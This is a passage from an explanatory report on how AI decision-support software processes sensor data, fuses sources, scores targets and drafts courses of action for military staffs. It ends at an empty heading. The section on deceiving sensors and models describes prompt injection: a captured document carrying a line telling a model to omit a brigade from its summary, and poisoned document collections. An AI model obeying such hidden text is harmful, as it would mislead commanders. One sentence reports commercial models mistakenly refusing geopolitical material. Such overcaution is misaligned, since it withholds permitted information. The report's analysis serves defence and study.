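# AI decision support in the early stages of military decision-making

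## The first steps of a military decision and where AI enters them

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, interpret and present information or options to a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such systems to spot threats in sensor data, sort and summarise intelligence, and suggest what a commander might do next. Whether the user is a junior analyst or a general, the software does most of its work before the decision, while headquarters staff are still watching events, comparing reports and arguing about what they mean.

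### An unknown column near a border

Suppose an army division guards a stretch of border with a hostile neighbour. At two in the morning an airborne radar picks up about twenty objects moving in a line along a road, thirty kilometres beyond the border. They could be tanks, supply lorries or a road-building crew.

Soldiers often describe what follows using the OODA loop, a model by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. People take in information, work out what it means, decide what to do, and do it. By then the situation has changed, so they begin again, and this repeated sequence is called the decision cycle. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain that militaries hope to run the whole loop faster with AI. After the radar contact, which belongs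 to the "observe" step, nearly everything in the next few hours belongs to "orient".

Intelligence staff work through their own cycle, which starts with direction. This means deciding what the commander needs to know, in what order of importance, and which sensors should look for it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) calls the most important questions "priority intelligence requirements", and planners break each one into narrower questions that a sensor can answer. In this example, "Is the neighbour preparing to attack?" became "Are armoured vehicles using the northern road at night?", which is why the aircraft's radar was pointed at that road.

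Collection is the gathering of information. The radar supplies the first data, a signals unit picks up a burst of coded radio traffic from the same valley, and a camera drone sets off for a closer look.

Processing turns raw data into something people can use. Software converts radar echoes into tracks, each with a speed and a heading. An image-recognition model labels fourteen of the vehicles in the drone's pictures "armoured". Data fusion combines reports from different sensors and sources into one picture of the same objects, in this case by linking the radio traffic to the tracks. The usual argument for AI at this stage is the volume of data. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that US drones had gathered more than 4 million hours of video in the Middle East by 2019, and that analysts went through such footage by eye before the Pentagon turned to AI in 2017.

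Armed forces disagree about where processing ends. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* includes analysis in processing, which gives the British cycle four steps. The U.S. Air Force separates the two, and under its doctrine staff send out urgent threat warnings straight after processing, before anyone has weighed all the sources together. The division's duty officer may therefore read "possible armour, heading for the border" while the column is still unidentified.

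During analysis, people and software try to identify the column. American doctrine splits this work into four actions. Analysts first file the new reports with related ones, such as earlier night movements in the valley. They then judge how reliable each source is and how credible its information is. Next, they compare the result with known facts and standing assumptions, for example that the neighbour exercises a tank battalion nearby every autumn. Finally, they decide what the movement means. To judge whether an attack is coming, they also look at mobilisation, the neighbour's past behaviour and civilian activity that might precede a military move. Suppose they conclude that the column is probably a tank company and that its purpose is unclear.

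Dissemination delivers that judgement to the people who need it. The U.S. Air Force cautions against circular reporting, in which intermediate agencies repeatedly pass on the same information. For example, a division that receives three messages about tanks may treat them as three separate confirmations when all of them are based on one label on one set of drone pictures.

The staff now has to give the commander options. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a US Army handbook, describes the steps. After receiving a mission, the staff analyses it, which includes systematically studying the enemy, terrain, weather and civilian population. The staff separates facts from assumptions and sets the criteria for judging the options later. Then it develops courses of action, the candidate plans it will offer the commander. For the column there might be four: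 keep watching with a second drone, move a reserve battalion to the likely crossing point, put artillery on alert, or telephone the neighbour's liaison officer. The staff analyses each one, typically by playing it through against the enemy's likely responses, compares them, and briefs the commander, which completes the work of the people and software that prepare the decision.

### How the cycles overlap

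In a working headquarters, the early steps of a military decision all run at the same time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) divides surveillance work into tasking, collecting, processing, exploiting and disseminating, and places it alongside both the intelligence cycle and the commander's cycle of planning, directing, monitoring and assessing. Units can carry out the surveillance steps in sequence, simultaneously or independently. For instance, live drone video can go directly to a commander without passing through other staff processes, so it can answer the commander's question while also serving as raw material for an analyst.

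Planning also feeds back into intelligence. When the staff studies the terrain, it may find that only one bridge on the northern road can carry a tank. Collectors then need to find out whether the column is heading for that bridge, so direction starts again while the earlier analysis is still under way.

Planning also continues after an operation begins. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a US Army paper on large-scale combat operations, describes one staff cell that controls the current fight, another that prepares the next, and a third that plans beyond it. Some steps still have a fixed order. Harrell criticises divisions that try to develop and analyse courses of action in a single meeting, because a staff cannot analyse an option it has not finished developing. Software that produces draft options in seconds would shorten the wait between these steps, but the second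 would still depend on the first.

### What counts as decision support

Specialists have not agreed on a single definition of AI decision support systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, July 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes one as software that performs six functions.

| Function | What the software does | In the case of the column |
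|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links them in one continuously updated knowledge base | Radar tracks, radio intercepts, drone video, weather and old reports from the valley sit together |
| Generate | Produces insights suited to each user's role | The intelligence officer gets an alert about unusual movement; the logistics planner gets a list of units short of fuel |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | An analyst makes a map that shows only night traffic on the northern road |
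| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Once the commander approves, the software drafts and sends the order to the reserve battalion |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the knowledge base | An ally receives the tracks but not the secret intercepts |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Coordinates reach the artillery's computers without retyping |

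"Automate" and much of "interface" come after the decision. The list fits large platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main product of this kind. It fits less well with a program that only labels vehicles, though such a program can influence a commander just as much. It therefore helps to sort systems by what they give the user as well, as Nadibaidze and colleagues do. Some describe ("twenty vehicles, fourteen armoured"), some predict ("at the border by dawn"), and some prescribe ("move the reserve battalion"). Many do more than one of these. The same researchers object to the word "support" if it implies that the software always helps, since it can also reduce a person's role in the decision.

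Computerised decision aids are much older than the current interest in AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date them to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees and gradually built expert knowledge into them. A rule-based aid always gives the same output for the same input. It might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, or sound an alarm whenever more than ten vehicles approach the border at night. An officer can read that rule, see why the alarm sounded, and know that nine vehicles would not set it off.

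Machine learning replaces much of the rule-writing with training. Developers show a model many examples, and training adjusts its internal values until its outputs fit them, so nobody has to write down what distinguishes a tank. Such a model can recognise vehicles from angles that no rule-writer thought of, but its users often cannot trace how it got from picture to label, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that AI classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. Large language models, which are AI models trained on text that can summarise, answer questions and propose plans, add a further layer. The original label may then be just one clause in a fluent paragraph that the staff read about the column.

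An autonomous weapon, by the usual definition, is a weapon system that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Software that identifies the column as tanks and recommends an artillery strike is decision support, whereas a drone that circles over the road, picks out a vehicle and hits it with no further human action is an autonomous weapon. Both might run the same recognition model, so the distinction depends on whether the output goes to a person or triggers the attack, not on how sophisticated the AI is. A single system can switch between the two with a change of setting. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s, for example, contained rule-based expert systems that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators switched that mode on.

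The distinction is clear in principle but can weaken in practice. Nadibaidze and colleagues worry about people becoming "rubber stamps" who approve recommendations they have had no real chance to examine. They also argue that years of diplomatic focus on autonomous weapons have drawn attention away from decision support, which may have more influence on how militaries use force.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

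Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels the column as tanks, and the duty officer reports tanks even though the drone picture on the next screen plainly shows canvas-topped lorries. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a border guard telephones to report heavy engines in the valley, and the officer ignores the report because no alert has appeared.

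The definition depends on what evidence the officer had. If the officer had only the label, and the label was usually right, believing it was a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the risk slightly differently, as wrongly trusting computer suggestions over human intuition and experience. But intuition can also be wrong, so an officer who overrules the software on a hunch has not necessarily done better.

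Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. After a week of alerts that turned out to be farm traffic, the officer may dismiss a correct alert about a tank company. Calibrated trust lies between the two failings and means relying on a system as much as its accuracy warrants. If the vehicle labels are right nineteen times in twenty on clear days and twelve times in twenty in fog, the officer should rely on them heavily on clear days and ask for a second source in fog. This is hard because the officer needs to know how accurate the labels are for that sensor in that valley, against an enemy who may be trying to make them less accurate.

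### Why early mistakes travel

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. A missed threat leaves little evidence. If no sensor covers a road, or if software filters out the vehicles detected there as civilian traffic, analysts have no report to question, the staff develops no options, and the commander never learns that there was a decision to make.

A wrong label does more visible damage, but people inside the process may find the error just as hard to notice. Suppose the vehicles are actually lorries. Once the database lists them as armoured, the analysts compare their movements with those of tank companies in the past. The staff includes a tank company in its study of the enemy, develops options for stopping tanks, and tests each option against tanks. The commander then receives several courses of action that all assume the vehicles are tanks, so comparing them won't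 reveal the error. The Center for Army Lessons Learned writes that even in staff work done entirely by people, early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

AI puts more of this early work into software, though the weakness existed before AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and they describe a "cascading effect" in which systems with no direct link to a weapon still shape later decisions about force. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, Annett goes further and expects orientation itself to become "machine-mediated". Annett treats the power to filter information and rank options mainly as an advantage to use against an adversary, but the same filtering also affects the commander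 who owns the software.

Because the cycles repeat, they give the staff a chance to correct an early mistake. A second drone at dawn may show the canvas tops, and the staff can then discard its options. This works if there is time for another look, if the new report does not just repeat the old label, and if someone is willing to reopen the question. Speed makes all three less likely. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, still list less time for cross-checking among the risks. If the reserve battalion has already moved, the neighbour will have seen it move and begun to orient too.

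Evidence on how well AI supports these early steps comes from accuracy tests, military exercises, experiments on people, simulated crises, investigations of past failures and reports from current wars. Secrecy limits nearly all of it. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not independently verify the accounts of wartime use they reviewed, and Wood and colleagues admit that discussing some systems takes "educated guesswork". Even Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had direct access to Maven, report that classification limited their analysis. The most open evidence therefore tends to come from laboratories and simulations, which are very different from the conditions in which duty officers work.

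## How software turns sensor data into warnings and candidate targets

An AI decision support system usually runs several programs in sequence to turn sensor data, such as radar echoes, into warnings on the duty officer's screen. One finds objects in images, and another links sightings of the same object. Others combine sources, look for unusual behaviour, score people or sites, and write up the results. Researchers publish on each of these techniques, often using ships, cars or crops as examples instead of tanks.

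Some commercial products combine most of the steps in this process. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which applies image and text models to data from satellites, radars, ship transponders and social media. Palantir says users can ask questions in ordinary language and set rules that trigger alerts.

### Finding and naming objects

Recognition starts with an image, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers. A survey of radar recognition, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), divides the work into detection, which locates regions of a large scene that may hold a target, and classification, which assigns each region to a category. The usual output is a rectangle around each detected object, with a label and a score between 0 and 1, so an object that the detector misses is not marked at all.

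The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has run the image-analysis side of Maven since 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes models that detect, identify and characterise objects in pictures and video. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), which argues for faster adoption, names two main uses: spotting changes from a known baseline, and following vehicles, ships or launchers over time. It describes the technology as mature and adoption as the remaining problem.

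Software trained to recognise vehicles in radar images may rely partly on the scenery, because it learns whatever separates the categories in its training images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types that has been the field's standard benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the correct vehicle type 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because it could infer the type from the surrounding ground. Shaya also tested networks on a newer set of civilian vehicle images, using scenes absent from their training, and found that erasing the background raised accuracy.

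When Shaya held the amount of training data fixed, accuracy depended mainly on how far the radar's viewing angle was from the nearest angle in the training set. Shaya then trained the network on images from the test angle for most vehicle types, but not for a few. The network misidentified most images of those few as types it had been trained on from that angle. So if an army's image library shows tanks from every side but a new launcher only from above, the software could report the launcher as a tank.

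### Linking sightings of the same object

A detection covers one moment, so to follow a vehicle, software has to match detections in each new picture to vehicles in the previous one. It uses each vehicle's last position and speed to predict where the vehicle should be, then compares the predictions with the new detections.

The simplest programs choose the single best overall pairing of detections with tracks. Joint probabilistic data association, a method described in *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025), instead calculates, for each track, the probability that each possible detection came from the tracked object and the probability that the sensor missed it. These probabilities add up to 1, and the new position estimate is an average of the detected and predicted positions, weighted by them. Suppose the software predicts that a lorry will be at kilometre 10.0, and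 the radar detects objects at 10.1 and 10.4. If the detections have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and a miss has a weight of 0.1, the new estimate is kilometre 10.18, ignoring sensor noise.

Objects that travel close together are the hardest to track. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) reports that ambiguity in its drone-tracking tests was greatest when drones stayed within three metres of each other and crossed repeatedly. When the drones were more than five metres apart, the software never swapped their identities. A swap attaches one vehicle's history to another, so a lorry that overtakes a tank may be tracked under the tank's record from then on.

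Matching data across different sensors is harder. Ships broadcast their identity and position by transponder through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Satellites can also locate a ship's radio emissions, but cannot tell which ship sent them. In *Pairing AIS with RF*, Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model to pair the two kinds of data, and tested it on real ship tracks with simulated satellite detections. The first version favoured ships with longer and more stationary tracks, regardless of which ship had sent the signal. Corrections helped, but the model still did worse than a much simpler rule that chose the nearest ship, allowing for time.

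A detected ship may have no matching AIS signal because its transponder is switched off. A program that matches every detection to a signal can therefore hide the ship that a coastguard is looking for. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) reports this kind of error with harbour-style camera matching, where the algorithm could attach another vessel's AIS data to a vessel that had none.

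Software also needs to match names across written reports. *BEACON* (2026) presents a system that merges references to the same hacker group across reports on cyberattacks. In one error analysis, missed merges, which split one group's record in two, were about ten times as common as false merges, which credit one group with another's attacks. In one false merge, the system confused Storm-1175 with Storm-0506.

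### Combining the sources

Engineers often describe data fusion with the JDL model, which the US Joint Directors of Laboratories proposed in the 1980s. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) lists its six levels. Level 0 prepares each source's data, levels 1, 2 and 3 refine estimates of objects, the situation and the threat respectively, and levels 4 and 5 deal with the fusion process and the user. For the column near the border, level 1 produces twenty vehicle tracks, level 2 groups them into a possible tank company with its supply lorries, and level 3 estimates whether they are preparing to attack.

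Fusion improves accuracy when sources make independent errors. If two radars each locate a vehicle to within about 100 metres, averaging their reports cuts the typical error to about 71 metres (100 divided by the square root of 2). But if the second report is a relayed copy of the first, the error stays at about 100 metres, while software that assumes the reports are independent still calculates 71.

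The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating related streams as independent produces overconfident estimates. In a computer network, circular reporting can spread that overconfidence from station to station, which *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls "rumor propagation". Exact methods avoid it by tracking where each piece of information came from. When the overlap between two sources is unknown, engineers can use covariance intersection, which gives up some precision to avoid overconfidence.

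### Detecting unusual behaviour

Warning and targeting require different analyses of the same data. A US intelligence official told The Cipher Brief that warning involves looking for departures from a baseline, whereas targeting requires distinctions, such as between combatants and non-combatants.

The simplest anomaly detectors use rules. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) flags a ship when its reported speed disagrees with its positions, when its position jumps further than a ship could sail, when it goes too long without reporting or when it turns too sharply. Other detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary voyages, the network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

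Whether behavior is unusual depends on context. A trawler circling for six hours is probably fishing, but a tanker doing the same is worth investigating. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) found that using separate thresholds for different ship types and activities made alerts more relevant.

Rare behaviour can be harmless. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) argues for basing labels on domain knowledge rather than on statistical rarity alone, and builds on a list of behaviours that includes straying from normal routes, unexpected port calls and close approaches to other vessels. Detectors can also miss threats that look normal. If a neighbouring country holds a tank exercise every October, a detector trained on past autumns will treat tanks in that month as routine, even in a year when they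 go on to cross the border.

### Scoring people and sites by resemblance

Some systems rank people or places by how closely they resemble known cases. Suppose analysts have confirmed fifty ammunition depots. They record features of each one, such as fencing, heavy lorries at night and distance from houses, and do the same for buildings that are not depots. Training on these examples gives each feature a weight. The software then adds up the weighted features of every other building in the region and ranks the buildings by their totals. Wood and colleagues describe the Israeli system Lavender as scoring people in a comparable way, from features such as messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence.

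The fifty example depots are ones that somebody found, so the model learns what poorly hidden depots look like. A farm cooperative may also have fences and night lorries, and in wartime people change address because they are fleeing. Even if the region contains no depots, the ranking still puts some building first, and only a check outside the ranking can show that the building is, for example, a grain store.

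### Searching and summarising with language models

At the end of the chain, a large language model may answer a staff officer's question from thousands of documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages, finds those closest to the question, ranks them and gives the best few to the model, which writes the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts errors by the step in which they occur. When writing the answer, the model may invent content, misread a passage, or rely on its training instead of the documents.

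*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi et al., 2026) tested AI systems that search documents for relevant passages and use them to answer questions. The test used 415 public reports about conflicts, sanctions and other security matters, split into some 55,000 passages. Search tools nearly always found the right report but found the exact passage less reliably. Even when given the right passages, models struggled to write good answers, especially to questions about inference and risk, which are the questions a staff is most likely to ask before a decision.

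Errors in selecting text are harder to notice. When Solopova and colleagues built their test, their system passed on only the eight closest passages, so a contradiction in the ninth would never have reached the model. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) adds that a search may return outdated text, which then shapes the answer. Solopova and colleagues also ran their own model because commercial services often refused geopolitical and humanitarian material by mistake. A headquarters tool that did the same would leave out information from the grimmest reports.

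The company Primer sells software that filters intercepted radio traffic, translates Russian speech and summarizes it in bullet points. Wood and colleagues warn that a poorly trained system of this kind could flag harmless local expressions as suspect, and an officer who reads only the bullet points would have no way to tell that they were harmless.

### When a score is a probability

A score of 0.9 beside the word "launcher" indicates a 90% chance that the object is a launcher only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of detections scored 0.8, which should be correct about 80% of the time.

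Ordinary training does not guarantee calibrated scores. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network's scores for whether an image contained a vehicle were too close to 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a correction curve to examples with known answers, which moved the scores towards the middle. Object detectors are harder to correct because a missed object has no score to adjust. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites findings that these detectors are miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

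Calibration can also fail when the season changes. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a model in 12 countries that identifies crops from three satellite images taken across a season. Its crop training had used only American examples. When the image dates did not match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply but the model's confidence stayed high. The researchers then changed only the dates at a fixed location, and concluded that timing explained much of the apparent loss of accuracy between continents. They could detect the problem by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring the uncertainty across its answers. A vehicle detector trained on summer fields could plausibly have the same problem in snow, though vehicles change far less with the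 season than crops do.

Detectors can also do worse in regions they were not trained on. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues trained car detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them in Utah, where roads, light and vehicles differ. They improved the results by training further on artificial Utah images, but generating those images required real Utah photographs labelled by whether they contained a vehicle. An army may have few such photographs of a country it has not yet fought in. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) also cautions that models trained on civilian images may do badly on military vehicles.

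Scores that are perfectly calibrated on a test set can still mislead if threats were common there and are rare in the field. Suppose half the test images showed launchers, and a score of 0.9 was right nine times in ten. On roads where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, a vehicle with the same score has just under a 1% chance of being one.

### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate is the share of all observed objects that are threats. Suppose the neighbour has 100,000 vehicles on its roads and 100 of them are missile launchers. A detector flags 90% of the launchers and 1% of the other vehicles. It produces 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

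A second check can change the picture completely, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes.

| Checks applied | Launchers still flagged | Other vehicles still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Second check with the same error rates and independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Second check that reads the same faulty record | 90 | 999 | 8% |
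| Second check that repeats a tenth of the false alarms and is otherwise independent | 81 | 109 | 43% |

Before any check, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 999. Each check flags 90% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles, so one flag raises the odds to 90 to 999, and an independent second flag raises them to 8,100 to 999. But requiring both flags increases the number of missed launchers from ten to 19 of the 100, because the second check misses nine that the first one flagged.

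It is hard to find two programs whose errors are independent, because both may use the same photograph, the same training images or the same target database, the official record of sites an armed force regards as possible military targets. If the first program has written "launcher" into a database and the second consults that entry, the second program's agreement adds no evidence. Using a different model may not help either. Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with one first trained on radar images, and both relied on the background. Shaya did not measure whether they failed on the same pictures, but their shared weakness makes that likely. A better second check would use another kind of evidence, such as a signals intercept or a report from a person who can see the road.

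### Where to set the alarm

Someone also has to choose how probable a threat must be before the system warns. Call that probability p, the cost of a false alarm C_false, and the cost of a missed threat C_miss. If the system warns, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

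which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

An air defence officer whose soldiers sleep within range of the launchers may think a missed launcher is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%, so the flag from the first check, with an 8% chance of being a launcher, warrants a warning. A diplomat who fears that an alert will frighten the neighbour into attacking may think a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 90%, so even the twice-checked flag, at 89%, does not warrant one. The two can agree on all the facts and probabilities and still want different thresholds. A software company that ships the product with a default threshold makes that choice for them, perhaps without noticing.

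The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. If a second drone goes to look, a false alarm wastes some fuel and an hour of flying. A false alarm that puts a vehicle on a list of candidate targets may end in civilian deaths, so the threshold for listing should be much higher. One system may therefore need several thresholds.

The formula needs a calibrated probability and assumes that the harm from each kind of error stays constant. In practice, the five-hundredth false alarm of the week does more harm than the first, because by then the analysts have stopped looking closely. A team that can inspect only 200 flags a day also has to decide how to handle the other 889.

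### Deceiving sensors and models

An opponent can also cause false alarms deliberately, by using decoys. Suppose the neighbour parks 300 dummy launchers that pass each check as often as real ones do. After the first check, they add 270 false flags to the existing 999, so the share of correct flags changes little. After the second, 243 decoys remain beside 81 real launchers and 10 ordinary vehicles, and the share of correct flags falls from 89% to 24%. Decoys are most useful against a side that checks carefully, because they pass the checks that remove ordinary mistakes.

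Camouflage causes missed threats. If it cuts each check's detection rate from 90% to 45%, both checks will detect only about 20 launchers in 100. Real pictures of camouflaged vehicles are hard to collect, so *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes using image generators to add camouflage to photographs of 15 types of military vehicle for training. A detector trained this way may still miss vehicles with camouflage patterns that nobody thought to include.

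Planted data can bypass the sensors. Grimm and colleagues cite a Malaysian-flagged oil tanker that falsified its AIS signals in 2023 while handling Iranian oil, and a Finnish Coast Guard report in late 2024 of tankers faking their positions to conceal visits to Russian ports. In such cases, the fusion software may work correctly and still show the ship in the wrong place. Comparing the broadcast with an independent radio detection helps, provided the software does not discard the conflicting detection.

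Language models give attackers another way to mislead the software. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A captured document could, for example, contain a line telling the model to leave one brigade out of its summary. They cite tests on groups of communicating AI agents in which some attacks succeeded every time when the setup lacked adequate safeguards. An attacker can also corrupt the collection of documents that the model searches, in which case the model may accurately summarize false information.

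### How errors pass down the chain

Information about uncertainty can be lost each time one program passes results to another. A detector may give a vehicle a 0.6 confidence score as a launcher, but if the database stores only the label, the next program receives "launcher". Tracking software then plots the launcher's route, the scoring model raises the rank of the barn where it stopped, and the language model writes that a launcher has been using the barn. If that summary is added to the document collection, a later search may return it as if it were a second source.

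Small error rates also add up. Five stages that are each right 95% of the time will all be right about 77% of the time, assuming their errors are independent and no later stage corrects an earlier one. Later stages do sometimes catch errors, for instance when an object labelled as a tank is moving at 120 kilometres an hour, which is too fast for a tank. Braga and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents did worse on longer tasks, partly because mistakes accumulated.

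Their proposed design would attach a chain of evidence to each recommendation, so that an officer could trace it to the original data. They have not built a prototype. For the barn, the chain would have to show the original picture, its date, the score of 0.6 and the fact that the second source was a copy of the first, and the officer would need time to look at it.

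## How simulations and language models produce recommended courses of action

When a staff begins to plan, software may already have supplied a picture of the enemy, for example twenty vehicles on the northern road, fourteen of them labelled "armoured". Other programs take that picture as given and produce a short list of courses of action, usually ranked, for the commander to choose from.

### From a situation to a ranked list

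Armed forces publish little about how their planning software works, so the fullest public account, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), describes a design rather than a working product. In this design, software carries out each of the planning steps a human staff would follow.

To give the software an aim, a language model first extracts the tasks stated in the order from higher headquarters, then infers the tasks it implies. An order to seize a hill may imply securing the road that leads there. Meanwhile, other programs map the enemy's forces. They start from a template of how the enemy arranges its forces according to doctrine, fit it to the real terrain, and add the units that sensors have found. A generative model then estimates where the unseen units are. Park and colleagues draw observed units with solid lines and estimated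 ones with dashed lines. This distinction is worth keeping because the simulated battle includes both.

Language models still miss much of what this first step requires. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and graded their analyses against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the models, analyses met 58% of requirements when a single document stated the answer and 33% when the model had to infer it. Models did especially badly at identifying what the commander still needed to know before deciding, meeting 31% of those requirements. About six in ten failures were omissions, which a reader can't find by checking only what is written. The test included no analyses by human staffs, so it cannot show whether officers would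 have done better.

Next, the software generates candidate plans and simulates each one. For a large formation, the simulator may show a whole unit as one symbol on a grid and assign the unit a number for its combat power. For a company, it can represent individual soldiers and vehicles. Because chance affects each battle, the software usually simulates a plan many times and counts how often it succeeds.

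Park and colleagues would compare plans on their probability of success, expected losses and reliability. To turn these measures into a single ranking, someone has to decide how much each one counts, and a screen that shows only the ranking hides that decision. Suppose one plan succeeds 70% of the time with 30 casualties, and another succeeds 60% of the time with 10. The first ranks higher only if the commander would accept two extra casualties for each extra percentage point of success.

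### Rules, reinforcement learning and language models

No program can simulate every plan. If each of fourteen ground units can cross a river by any of four bridges, there are about 268 million possible combinations, even without considering timing. The main methods differ in how they choose which plans to try.

The oldest method uses rules and optimisation. Engineers write physical limits and doctrine as rules, such as which bridges can carry a tank and how far artillery can shoot. The software then searches for the best plan within those rules, judged by a stated measure such as how quickly a reserve battalion can reach the river. A staff officer can inspect the rule that excluded an option, but Park and colleagues argue that rule-based simulations can't capture enough of the variables in a modern battle.

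Reinforcement learning replaces some of those rules with practice. A program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it picks its next action. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the points from the first step, r₁ those from the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later points count for less. The designer decides what earns points.

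*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that applies this method to small units. The prototype sets two squads of about ten soldiers against each other in a digital copy of a mock village at a California training centre. Corbett wants a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 to produce an answer within six hours, which may be all the time a small unit has to plan. The time limit is demanding because game-playing agents have needed days or weeks of training, and an agent trained for one village and one enemy may need retraining for the next.

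Language models avoid that retraining. In *COA-GPT*, an early experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and extracts from doctrine. The model had to give each friendly unit one order. The researchers then played out the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, where the force had to cross a river and destroy the defenders.

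The model wrote a plan in seconds, and a user could ask for changes in ordinary language. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers made the same two requests every time. They first asked for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. They then asked for the scout to go to one bridge and for most of the remaining units to attack the enemy artillery in two groups. They generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

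Even without those requests, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier reinforcement-learning programs, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With the requests, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. However, the language model's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because its units followed one order for the whole battle, while the human and the other programs could keep adjusting. The experiment showed that a language model could produce playable plans quickly. It is weaker evidence of how good those plans would be elsewhere, because it used one map and the two requests amounted to tactical advice for that map.

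In COA-GPT, the revisions came from a person. *IFPV (2026)* instead describes a closed loop in which software drafts a plan, an adversarial simulation tests it, and measurements from the simulation guide the next draft. This can remove obvious weaknesses but also produce plans that rely on the simulator's mistakes. For example, if simulated enemy reserves never use the southern road, successive drafts will tend to leave it unguarded.

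Commercial products mix these methods. Vincent (2026) reports in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* that US Special Operations Command is buying a prototype of Omega, a planning system, for up to $7.5 million. Smack's chief executive says Omega combines classical planning algorithms with reinforcement learning, uses outside language models only for narrow tasks, and lets commanders repair a plan in seconds when the situation changes.

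### Thunderforge and the Pentagon's newer projects

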